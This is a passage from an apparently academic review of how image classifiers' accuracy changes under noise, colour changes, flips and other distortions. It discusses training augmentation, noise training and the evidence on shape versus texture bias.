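Bunne and colleagues trained a small network to find the largest changes that would leave AlexNet's labels intact. It learned to make weak colour changes and rotations of only a few degrees. They had to give colour extra weight in the training, because the small network learned geometric changes much faster. They suggest that the small network may have found only weak colour changes because AlexNet is sensitive to colour.

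### Where the edge rule fails

The rule correctly separates brightness changes from inversion, but it underestimates the damage from several other changes.

Lowering the contrast doesn't reverse any edges, but it lowered ResNet-50's score by more than 30 points in both tests described earlier. One reason is that networks usually add a constant to a filter's output before applying ReLU. If the constant is −0.5, an output of 2.8 becomes 2.3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Cutting the contrast to a tenth scales every filter output by the same factor, so 2.8 becomes 0.28. Adding the constant then gives −0.22, which ReLU sets to zero, removing the edge.

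A wrong white balance setting has roughly the same effect as scaling each colour channel by a separate factor and then applying the camera's other colour processing. It mostly preserves the outlines, but model performance still drops by about 11 points.

**Missing channels.** De and Pedersen found some of the largest losses when they removed one or two channels, even though this reverses no edges in the channels that remain. The middle column gives the remaining channels' share of luma, a standard estimate of lightness that weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114.

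| Channels kept | Share of luma, % | ResNet: drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 89 | 11.3 |
| Green and blue | 70 | 17.7 |
| Green | 59 | 33.9 |
| Red and blue | 41 | 29.7 |
| Red | 30 | 35.0 |
| Blue | 11 | 59.7 |

The loss tends to grow as the share of luma shrinks, which suggests that the network relies on much the same pattern of light and dark as people do. The magenta cast from combining red and blue must also have caused errors, because VGG19 lost 47 points with both channels and 45 with red alone, even though the second channel added information.

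The wrong labels also suggest that a colour cast can be evidence for a wrong answer as well as hide the right one. De and Pedersen report that networks labelled most of the blue images as underwater objects, such as jellyfish, or as night scenes. When they set every hue to red, the networks favoured labels such as "pomegranate", "red wine" and "meat market".

Larger networks tolerated the loss of colour information better. EfficientNet is a family of CNNs that increase in size from B0 to B7. Given only the blue channel, B0 lost 59 points and B7 lost 23. On greyscale images, B0 lost 10 points and B7 lost 5. The larger versions also take higher-resolution images, so size alone may not explain the improvement.

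The effect of "removing a channel" depends on the image format. De and Pedersen also converted the photographs to CIELAB and YCbCr, two formats that store lightness separately from colour, and set one colour channel at a time to zero. The ResNet lost 6 or 9 points in CIELAB, depending on the channel, and 20 or 39 in YCbCr. Zero is neutral in CIELAB, but the neutral value in the usual 8-bit version of YCbCr is 128, so zero produces a strong colour cast.

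### Independent noise in colour and intensity

Noise drawn separately for each pixel can do little harm if it affects only colour. When De and Pedersen added Gaussian noise to the two colour channels of YCbCr and left the luma alone, the ResNet lost 1.5 points. They do not say how strong the noise was, so stronger colour noise could do more damage.

Rodner and colleagues compared several kinds of noise in their study of bird, flower and pet images. They used the HSI format, which stores hue, saturation and intensity (the average of the three colour channels). On flowers, intensity noise with a standard deviation of 16 brightness levels (a sigma of about 0.06) cut AlexNet's accuracy from 87.0% to 43.6%. Separate noise in red, green and blue did slightly less harm, as did hue noise drawn separately for each pixel. Saturation noise and a single random hue shift applied to the whole picture both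 had little effect. On birds, too, intensity noise was the most harmful kind of Gaussian noise and saturation noise the least.

Filter arithmetic explains part of this ranking. Intensity noise adds the same random value z to each channel of a grey pixel, so a filter with the same weights in all three channels receives 3z, with a standard deviation of 3σ. Independent noise in the three channels partly cancels, and its sum has a standard deviation of only √3σ, so intensity noise is about 1.7 times as strong for this filter. Saturation noise moves the channels apart without changing their average, so it cancels completely unless a value reaches the end of the scale.

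On flowers and pets, hue noise did nearly as much damage as intensity noise, although by the same calculation it should be as harmless as saturation noise, since it also preserves the average. The network must also use filters that compare colours, and neighbouring pixels with unrelated hues disrupt those filters. A global hue shift keeps neighbouring pixels' hues the same distance apart on the colour wheel, which may be why it did much less harm.

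Pepper noise, which sets random values to zero, is another kind of colour noise when applied to each channel separately. On the bird images, zeroing only 4% of the values lowered accuracy by 20% for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and by 10% for VGG19, although people could hardly see the difference.

### When colour identifies the object

The loss in greyscale varies widely between classes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) tested GoogLeNet on greyscale versions of the ImageNet test photographs and grouped the results by object type.

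| Group | Change in greyscale, % |
|---|---|
| Dishes of food | −67 |
| Fruits | −60 |
| Vegetables | −43 |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3 |
| Measuring instruments | −1 |
| Seats | 0 |
| Electronic equipment | 0 |

Much of this difference comes from the training photographs. The paper found that objects in the unaffected groups varied widely in colour, so colour could not have been much help to the network in identifying them. Colour is more useful for recognising ripe lemons, most of which are yellow, than chairs, which can be any colour.

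Global hue shifts hardly affected AlexNet's accuracy on flowers in Rodner and colleagues' tests, even though colour seems an obvious cue for identifying them. The shifts may have been too small to make one species resemble another, or the network may have relied more on petal shape and pattern.

Images of stained tissue could be more vulnerable to colour changes. The usual pair of dyes colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the surrounding material pink, and the exact shades vary between laboratories. A hue shift could make nuclei harder to distinguish from their surroundings, which matters for diagnosis, although nuclei are also darker and a network could still use that difference. None of the colour studies discussed here tested tissue, so we can't tell from them how large any loss of accuracy would be.

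Networks can also recover some colour information from other cues. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict an object's usual colour from the features of larger networks. With DINOv2's features, the classifiers were right for about 77% of colour images and 44% of greyscale ones, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The features of a greyscale image therefore still carry some information about the object's usual colour, which may help explain why greyscale conversion does only moderate harm on average.

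Varied colours may help a network withstand noise. Rodner and colleagues added very weak noise, with a standard deviation of one brightness level, to their bird photographs and compared the 100 most sensitive images with the 100 least sensitive. The most sensitive images tended to show low-contrast birds, while the least sensitive often showed birds with distinctive colour patterns. Hues were also significantly more varied in the least sensitive images, with an average entropy (a measure of variety) of 6.12, compared with 5.51 in the most sensitive.

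## How much of the difference comes from training?

A model may tolerate a change because its training images already contained it. Photographs vary in tilt and lighting, and a mirrored street scene looks as natural as the original. The usual ImageNet recipe also crops training photographs at random and mirrors half of them, and many recipes randomly vary the colours. Visible sensor noise is probably rare in the training images, partly because shrinking a photograph averages much of it away. The usual recipe doesn't add any noise either. Upside-down scenes and photographic negatives must be rarer still.

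This hypothesis fits the ranking of the accuracy drops, but none of the studies discussed here measured how often training photographs are tilted or noisy. A better test is to change the training images and see whether the network's tolerance changes too.

Much of the difference comes from training in the case of colour and rotation. Training on random colour shifts cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy loss under such shifts from 21 points to 2, as described earlier. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks trained on upright MNIST digits lost about 55% of their accuracy on rotated ones, while networks trained on rotated digits lost only 1% to 2% on upright ones. The upright-trained networks got about 40% of the rotated digits right, partly because a 0 looks much the same at any angle.

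### The two mirror images

Nothing in a plain CNN's design favours left-right over up-down mirroring, yet the first costs ResNet-50 0.2 points and the second 25. Let H be a left-right flip, V an up-down flip and T a transposition, which swaps an image's rows and columns. Transposing an image turns one flip into the other:

VT = TH.

Now take a trained network f and transpose all its filters to make a second network, f′. Every weight in f′ meets the same pixel value in a transposed image as it did in the original, so f′(Tx) = f(x) for any image x. It follows that

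f′(VTx) = f′(THx) = f(Hx).

The second network therefore handles up-down flips of transposed photographs exactly as well as the first handles left-right flips of ordinary ones. Training on the same images, all transposed, would produce such a network, because the random starting weights have no preferred direction either. The difference between 0.2 and 25 points must then come from the training images, including any augmentation. The same reasoning applies to vision transformers that learn their position codes from scratch.

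The argument explains only why models tolerate one flip better than the other. It does not show that training explains why they tolerate a small rotation better than noise, since pooling and other design choices also affect that difference.

### Photographs or augmentation?

Image models may tolerate left-right flips better than up-down flips because photographs show cars and dogs facing both ways but rarely upside down. The cause could also be augmentation, which mirrors training images left to right but not top to bottom. Training the same network on the same photographs with no flips, with left-right flips and with up-down flips could separate these explanations. If the network trained without flips lost only a fraction of a point of accuracy on mirrored images, the photographs alone would be enough to explain its tolerance.

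ImageNet models trained without flips are hard to find. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, describe left-right flipping as "in practice always used". Colour jitter is less common. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, for example, left it out when training their ImageNet models.

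The closest evidence comes from *MOO* (2026), which tests networks that identify individual cows and scores them by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. A network trained only on left flanks, without flips, scored 0.99 on left views and 0.96 on right views. When flips were added to its training, it scored 0.99 on both. Flip augmentation was therefore not essential for recognising cows that faced the other way.

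A cow's right flank has a different coat pattern from its left, so this is not quite a mirroring test. If the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, as networks for this task often do, it may already have learned from flipped images.

*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) compares ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with networks built to give the same answer for an image and its mirror image. It finds that mirrored images are consistent with the rest of CIFAR-10, but that the mirror-invariant networks were more accurate than ordinary networks trained without augmentation. This suggests that the ordinary networks had not learned everything about mirroring from the photographs alone. Together with the cattle result, this makes it likely that both the photographs and the augmentation contribute, but neither study shows how much each contributes for ImageNet.

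Bökman and Kahl show how a network can store what it learns from flips. They trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 with flip augmentation and found that most of its first-layer filters were either nearly symmetrical or had a near mirror image elsewhere in the layer. Two such filters, followed by ReLU, give these outputs:

| Filter | Row 0, 0, 9, 9 | Mirrored row 9, 9, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
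| 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |
| Sum | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

Mirroring the row swaps the two filters' outputs. If the next layer gives both the same weight, their total contribution stays the same. A flip can therefore reverse every vertical edge without changing the label.

With some photographs, a network could become tolerant of mirroring without such pairs or any augmentation. Bökman and Kahl also describe images in which the important features always appear in both orientations, as the two sides of a face seen from the front might. A network that recognises only one orientation would still find it after a flip.

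### Training on one kind of distortion

If exposure is what matters, training on noise should make a network tolerate noise. In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted photographs of 16 everyday categories, each on one kind of distortion at a range of strengths. Every network outperformed the human viewers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, so the ResNet-50 design can tolerate strong noise.

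The tolerance did not carry over to other kinds of noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, did no better than guessing (about 6% correct) on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on uniform noise did almost as badly on salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise, but from informal comparisons they expected people to do about equally well on both kinds.

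Training on more kinds of distortion did not make networks good at handling one they had not seen. Two further networks were each trained on every distortion except one of the two noise types. They did well on all eight kinds of image they had trained on but got only 11% to 14% right on the noise left out. A network trained specifically on that noise got more than 70% right.

The way the experimenters made the images may explain this. They cut the contrast to 30% before adding the noise, which put all clean pixel values between 0.35 and 0.65. A pure black or white pixel was therefore always noise, and a network could learn to ignore it and rely on its undamaged neighbours. That rule helps little when noise slightly alters every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

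### How far training on noise closes the gap

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got much better results with weaker noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the photographs in each batch. They trained one version with noise at a sigma of 0.5 and another with noise at five strengths from 0.08 to 0.38, the same five that ImageNet-C uses for its Gaussian noise.

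In a third version, a small second network learned which noise caused the most classification errors, while the classifier learned to resist it. The noise still had to be independent from pixel to pixel. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which for the altered photographs is the average over the five severity levels.

| Test photographs | Standard | Sigma 0.5 | Five strengths | Learned noise |
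|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 67 | 65 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 | 64 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 | 70 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 41 | 43 |
| Average of the 12 corruptions other than noise | 42.3 | 47.1 | 45.2 | 47.7 |

Training on Gaussian noise at the five strengths reduced the drop in score caused by that noise from 47 points to 9, while a brightness change still lowered the score by 8. At these strengths, the training removed nearly all of the difference between noise and brightness, and it did not lower the score on unaltered photographs.

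That is the most favourable case, because the training and test noise were the same. A fairer test used speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas and is not among the benchmark's 15 main corruptions. A network trained on speckle noise scored 55% under Gaussian noise, recovering a little over half of the lost accuracy.

Training on Gaussian noise also helped with impulse noise, which is much like the salt-and-pepper noise in the 2018 experiments. Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiments used far stronger noise. Before clipping, and allowing for the reduced contrast, the strongest uniform noise in those experiments was equivalent to a sigma of about 1.7 on an ordinary photograph, over four times that of the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The 2018 networks also started from random weights, and Rusak and colleagues got worse results when their own networks did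 too.

These gains were measured on the benchmark's compressed photographs, even though compression removed most of the benefit in Ford and colleagues' tests. Rusak and colleagues list three differences from that work: they used a different network, started from a pretrained model, and left half of each batch clean. The clean half may also explain why they found almost none of the losses on fog and contrast that Yin and colleagues had reported.

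A simple linear model shows why noise training works. Suppose a feature has variance v in clean images, and a network reads it with added noise of variance σ². The weight that minimises the squared error is then smaller than the best weight for clean images by the factor

v / (v + σ²).

When a model is trained with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, a strong feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 keeps 96% of the weight it would have after training on clean images. A faint feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps half. Noise training therefore makes the model rely less on faint features.

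### Similarity between training and test distortions

The experiments on salt-and-pepper, speckle and Gaussian noise suggest that tolerance spreads to similar distortions but not to very different ones. Mintun and colleagues tried to measure that similarity. They ran transformed images through a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation and took the values in its last hidden layer as features. The position f(t) of a transformation t is the average of these features over 100 images. The distance from a set of augmentations A to a corruption c is then

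d = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where f̄(c) is the average position of 100 random versions of the corruption.

They used the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a few relevant examples can be enough. In one test, networks trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until its share of the mixture was almost zero. If the same holds for noise that occurs naturally in photos, even a small share of visibly noisy training images should have made standard networks tolerant of noise. The networks' poor results would then mean that such images are very rare in the training set or that their noise is much weaker than the benchmark's.

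Mintun and colleagues then combined nine basic transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour, in all 512 possible ways and trained a CIFAR-10 network with each combination. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in the benchmark, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the training transformations to the corruption was above 0.6. Some similarities were unexpected. Solarisation reduced the distance to impulse noise because both insert brightly coloured pixels, and sideways shifts reduced the distance to motion blur because several shifted copies laid over one another look like a blur.

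The correlation was poor for brightness, one of the changes that networks tolerate best. The method also compares augmentations for one corruption at a time, so it cannot show that exposure explains why noise does more harm than a brightness change, even though it can predict which training will help with noise.

Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark to test how well the benefits carry over to new corruptions. They designed 30 corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, adjusting the strengths so that a standard ResNet-50 made about as many errors on both benchmarks. They fixed this procedure before looking at any results for the augmentations. The table shows how much each augmentation lowered the error rate compared with the standard ResNet-50.

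| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C, points | Gain on dissimilar corruptions, points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen transformations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple transformations) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned noise, from Rusak and colleagues | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (images distorted by another network) with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

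Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix, which uses a wider range of transformations, kept more than half. The learned-noise network (a variant whose noise could be correlated between neighbouring pixels) still did well on new corruptions that resembled noise. It cut the error on "blue sample noise", which scatters dark pixels over the image, from 69% to 36%, but the error on "inverse sparkles" barely changed, from 76.7% to 76.1%.

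### The blind-spot argument

*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) argues that the cause lies in the training objective, because ordinary training penalises wrong answers but not the use of unstable features. If fine texture helps to predict the labels in the training set, the network will learn to use it, and anything that disturbs the texture will then disrupt its predictions.

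Rajput proves this for a simple linear model. In its one-dimensional form, the quantity to predict is

y = s + ρn + ε,

where s is the main signal, n is a secondary feature such as texture, ρ is the strength of its influence and ε is unpredictable. Both s and n have a normal distribution, with variance 1 here. The predictor has two parts: an encoder that turns the image into features, and a decoder that turns the features into an answer.

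The proof has three steps. A predictor that ignores n has an average squared error at least ρ² above the minimum, so the best predictor must use n, and its answer must change by ρ when n rises by 1. If the decoder can magnify a change in the features by at most a factor of L, the features themselves must change by at least ρ/L. Noise with standard deviation σ therefore moves them by a mean squared distance of at least

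σ²ρ²/L².

With ρ = 0.5, L = 2 and σ = 0.1, the typical movement is at least 0.025. The general form of this bound has an extra constant that depends on the data. Neither more data nor a larger network removes this minimum.

The theorem applies only if n affects the answer even when s is known, which excludes features that merely tend to occur with the signal. It also assumes a linear relation, squared error and a limit on L. Rajput offers only a rough extension to real networks, and the calculated minimum was 100 to 1,000 times too loose on a small vision transformer.

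Halving every feature and doubling the decoder's output doesn't change any answers, but it doubles L and cuts the minimum to a quarter. So the size of the movement alone isn't enough to predict how many labels will change.

The theory predicts that random noise will disturb a network, because noise has a component in every direction, including the ones that helped predict the labels. It also predicts that training against worst-case changes may make the network less sensitive in one direction but leave it sensitive in others. The theorem covers small additions to the image, and flips are large changes, so the theory makes no prediction about them and does not explain why networks tolerate geometric transformations better than noise.

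To reduce sensitivity to noise, Rajput penalises the distance between an image's features and those of a noisy copy during training. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 40.0% under noise with a sigma of 0.1. With the penalty, accuracy was 93.4% on clean images and 80.4% on noisy ones.

However, the improved network was also trained to label the noisy copies, which seems to account for the gain. Rajput separated the effect of this training from that of the penalty in the small vision transformer, by training simple classifiers on its sixth-layer features. At sigma 0.1, the classifiers were 52.4% accurate after ordinary training, 73.7% after training on noisy copies without the penalty, and 72.9% with it. These figures come from single training runs, so the last two are effectively equal.

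The strength of the training noise mattered a great deal. The table gives the same transformer's accuracy in per cent.

| Sigma in training | Clean | Test sigma 0.05 | Test sigma 0.10 | Test sigma 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 73.2 | 46.1 |
| 0.10 | 80.9 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 54.5 |
| 0.20 | 81.3 | 78.0 | 74.6 | 69.1 |

At each noise strength tested, the network trained at that strength did best, as the exposure hypothesis predicts. Networks trained on noise that was too weak lost up to 23 points, while those trained on noise that was too strong lost little more than one.

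Researchers disagree about whether to vary the strength of the noise added during training. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) varies it to stop networks from memorising one noise level. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, training with several strengths gave better results on noise, while training with a single high strength did so on other corruptions.

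### Training on very large collections

Larger training sets should contain more noisy, faded and badly lit pictures, so models trained on them should tolerate those flaws better. In the 2021 regression described earlier, Geirhos and colleagues found that the size of the training set mattered for performance on distorted images in general.

Mintun and colleagues' results agree in part. A large CNN first trained on loosely labelled web images had an error rate of 38.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 58.1% for their standard ResNet-50. Its error rate was similar, at 39.2%, on corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, so its advantage was not limited to one benchmark. But it was also a much larger network than the ResNet-50, so training may not explain the whole advantage.

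EfficientNet-B0 allows a better comparison because Mintun and colleagues tested both the ordinary version and one trained with the Noisy Student method, which adds a huge collection of unlabelled images. The extra training lowered the error from 55.7% to 52.1% on ImageNet-C, but only from 53.4% to 52.2% on the dissimilar corruptions. For a network this small, the extra images helped much less than adding noise directly to the training images helped ResNet-50 on noise.

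More recent evidence on noise is also mixed. Kim and colleagues found that noise reduced accuracy about as much in CLIP-based transformers as in supervised ones of the same design, although CLIP models learn from far more images. Rajput measured the ratio of the spread of features within each class to the distance between classes, where a lower ratio means better separation. Noise with a sigma of 0.1 raised this ratio by 8% in a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and by 45% in a small one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The two networks differ in size and were tested on different images, so pretraining may explain only part of the difference.

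## Does reliance on shape or texture explain the difference?

Training also determines which parts of an image a network uses as evidence. A network could recognise a cat by its fur or its outline, since either is enough in many ordinary photographs. This suggests another explanation for the pattern, and it comes in two versions.

One explanation is that networks recognise objects mainly by their texture. Noise overwrites fine patterns such as fur and grass, while a small tilt barely changes them. Another is that networks rely mainly on objects' outlines and the arrangement of their parts, which stay in place when the colours change.

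| Change to the image | If networks rely on texture | If networks rely on shape | Do the predictions conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tilt | Small drop | Small drop | No |
| Mild colour change | Small drop | Small drop | No |
| Quarter turn | Small drop, if the texture looks similar in every direction | Large drop, if the network learned upright shapes | Yes |
| Strong noise | Large drop | Smaller drop, as long as outlines stay visible | Yes |
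| Texture smoothed away | Large drop | Small drop | Yes |
| Patches shuffled | Small drop | Large drop | Yes |

The two versions predict the same outcome for small tilts and mild colour changes, so the results for those changes don't favour either one. Earlier results count against both versions in their simplest form. Fur still looks like fur after a quarter turn, yet the turn lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26 points. Inversion keeps every outline in place, but it lowered accuracy by 41 to 86 points.

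### Cue-conflict images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture, using images in which the two disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. Four standard CNNs had labelled all the originals correctly, so they could recognise each cue by itself.

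Ten people and the four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The instructions to the people favoured neither cue. The usual summary of the results is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

where a shape answer for the example is "cat" and a texture answer is "elephant". People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figures for the networks were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people, whom the experimenters asked to go by texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

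Geirhos and colleagues then tried to make the networks rely on shape instead of texture. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%.

To check that stylising images removed their texture cues, researchers trained networks that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Such a network had the right label among its top five guesses 70% of the time with ordinary photographs, but only 10% of the time with stylised images. Small patches of ordinary photographs therefore contain enough information to classify many ImageNet images, which makes the texture explanation plausible.

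Geirhos and colleagues argue that a network that relies on shape should withstand noise better, because noise easily distorts local textures but leaves shapes relatively stable. The table below gives their benchmark results for ResNet-50, converted as before from scores relative to AlexNet.

| Training images | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under Gaussian noise, % | Drop from noise, points | Drop from brightness, points |
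|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 | 29 | 47 | 8 |
| Stylised | 60 | 37 | 23 | 5 |
| Both | 75 | 41 | 33 | 7 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 77 | 33 | 44 | 8 |

Training only on stylised images halved the accuracy lost to noise, even though the network had never seen noisy images. The loss was smaller partly because the network started from a lower accuracy, but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy, 61% compared with 38%.

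It was not more robust overall. Its average error score over all 15 corruptions was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7, partly because it was less accurate to begin with. It did particularly badly on blurred images. The large improvement that Geirhos and colleagues report, to 69.3, came from training on both kinds of image.

### Shape bias without robustness

Training on stylised images increases shape bias, but it also shows the network a much wider variety of images, which can improve robustness by itself. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They converted photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into black-and-white edge drawings, which remove texture without adding new styles.

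They trained ResNet-18s first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. All the networks were about 87% accurate on clean photographs. The table shows each network's answers to 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and its average accuracy on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias, % | Accuracy on corrupted images, % |
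|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Training on the blended images gave the best accuracy, with fewer than half as many shape answers as the edge drawings produced. The pattern was the same for a ResNet-50, which was 58% accurate after ordinary training, 52% with edge drawings and 78% with stylised photographs. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

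They describe the edge network as more shape-biased than the stylised one, because it gave more shape answers and because shuffling patches of the image hurt its performance more. The usual formula reverses that order, because the stylised network gave only two texture answers and the formula ignores its 64 answers that matched neither cue. By either measure, the ranking by shape bias doesn't match the ranking by robustness.

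The average over 15 corruptions doesn't show a more relevant difference on speckle noise, where the edge network was 67.8% accurate and the ordinary one 61.3%. The network with more shape bias therefore withstood noise better. But Mummadi and colleagues had also randomly varied the mean and spread of the edge network's features during training, which could account for some of the gain.

In another experiment, they left the ordinary network's filters unchanged and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift each feature, on images with speckle noise. Accuracy on those images rose from 61.3% to 82.7%. When they retrained on stylised images instead, shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network had therefore already learned features that withstand noise and features that respond to shape, but gave them too little weight.

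Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) compared a much wider range of augmentations in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*. They trained 39 ResNet-50s, each with a different augmentation, on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on the 17 image sets from the 2021 comparison of people with 52 models. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on the five sets of sketches, silhouettes and other restyled images, but worse on the other 12.

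The better results on the five sets are partly circular, because those sets include the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias. The worse results may not hold for noise alone. Golpayegani and colleagues call the 12 sets the "Noise" group, but it also includes rotated, greyscale and false-colour images, and they show the relation only as a curve fitted to the whole group.

Some augmentations with no obvious connection to shape also helped. Golpayegani and colleagues raised accuracy on the 12 sets from 43.0% to 46.8% by adding horizontally shifted copies of the photographs to the originals. However, this doubled the size of the training set, and the additional training may explain some of the gain.

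### Removing one cue at a time

The cue-conflict test may also exaggerate how much networks depend on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of it:

- The "textures" contain more than texture. The image of a boat with the texture of chairs, for example, includes colours and recognisable pieces of chair.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the image contains more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's.
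- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports the point about backgrounds. When they cut the textures out along the outlines of objects and left the background white, CNNs preferred texture less strongly than they did with the style-transfer images.

Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network may classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant because the skin is more conspicuous, even though it could recognise an ordinary cat with the fur texture removed. They measured reliance by removing one cue at a time and recording the remaining accuracy.

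They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a grid of nine patches and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they shuffled 36 patches, each about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which blurs small variations but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

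Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose its category from written names instead of icons. The table shows relative accuracy in per cent.

| Viewer | Greyscale | Texture smoothed | 9 patches shuffled | 36 patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
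| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8 | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a recent CNN) | 96.9 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| EfficientNet | 98.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 85.9 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 21.7 |
| ViT | 97.7 | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| DeiT (a ViT trained only on ImageNet) | 96.9 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 73.0 |
| CLIP ViT | 98.4 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. If it recognised objects by texture alone, shuffling 36 patches should have done little harm, because each patch kept its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

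The same design kept 62% when trained with a modern recipe, which runs longer and uses much stronger augmentation, so the weakness doesn't come from the architecture alone. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 also had modern recipes and kept less than a quarter. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from similarities between the augmentation and the test, since one common augmentation cuts pieces out of the training images.

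### How much of each cue did the tests remove?

Comparing 80% with 28% isn't fair because the two changes removed different amounts of the cues they targeted. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 patches left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have shown a greater reliance on texture.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the patches meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams of an eight-by-eight shuffle onto otherwise intact images. The seams alone reduced ResNet-50's score to 54%, while the full shuffle reduced it to 7%, so the seams do considerable harm but can't explain the whole loss.

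Two other choices affected the size of the gap. First, the main results count an answer as correct only if the network gives the category a probability above 50%. Counting the most probable category instead raises ResNet-50's score for local shape from 28% to 36%. Second, the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average was 62% with texture smoothed and 24% with local shape disrupted, so texture mattered more than it did for the 800 selected photographs.

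In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) got almost the opposite result. Their ResNet-101 was 98.9% accurate on 1,200 ordinary images from the same 16 categories. Accuracy was still 84.8% on shuffled images but fell to 32.6% when they removed the texture.

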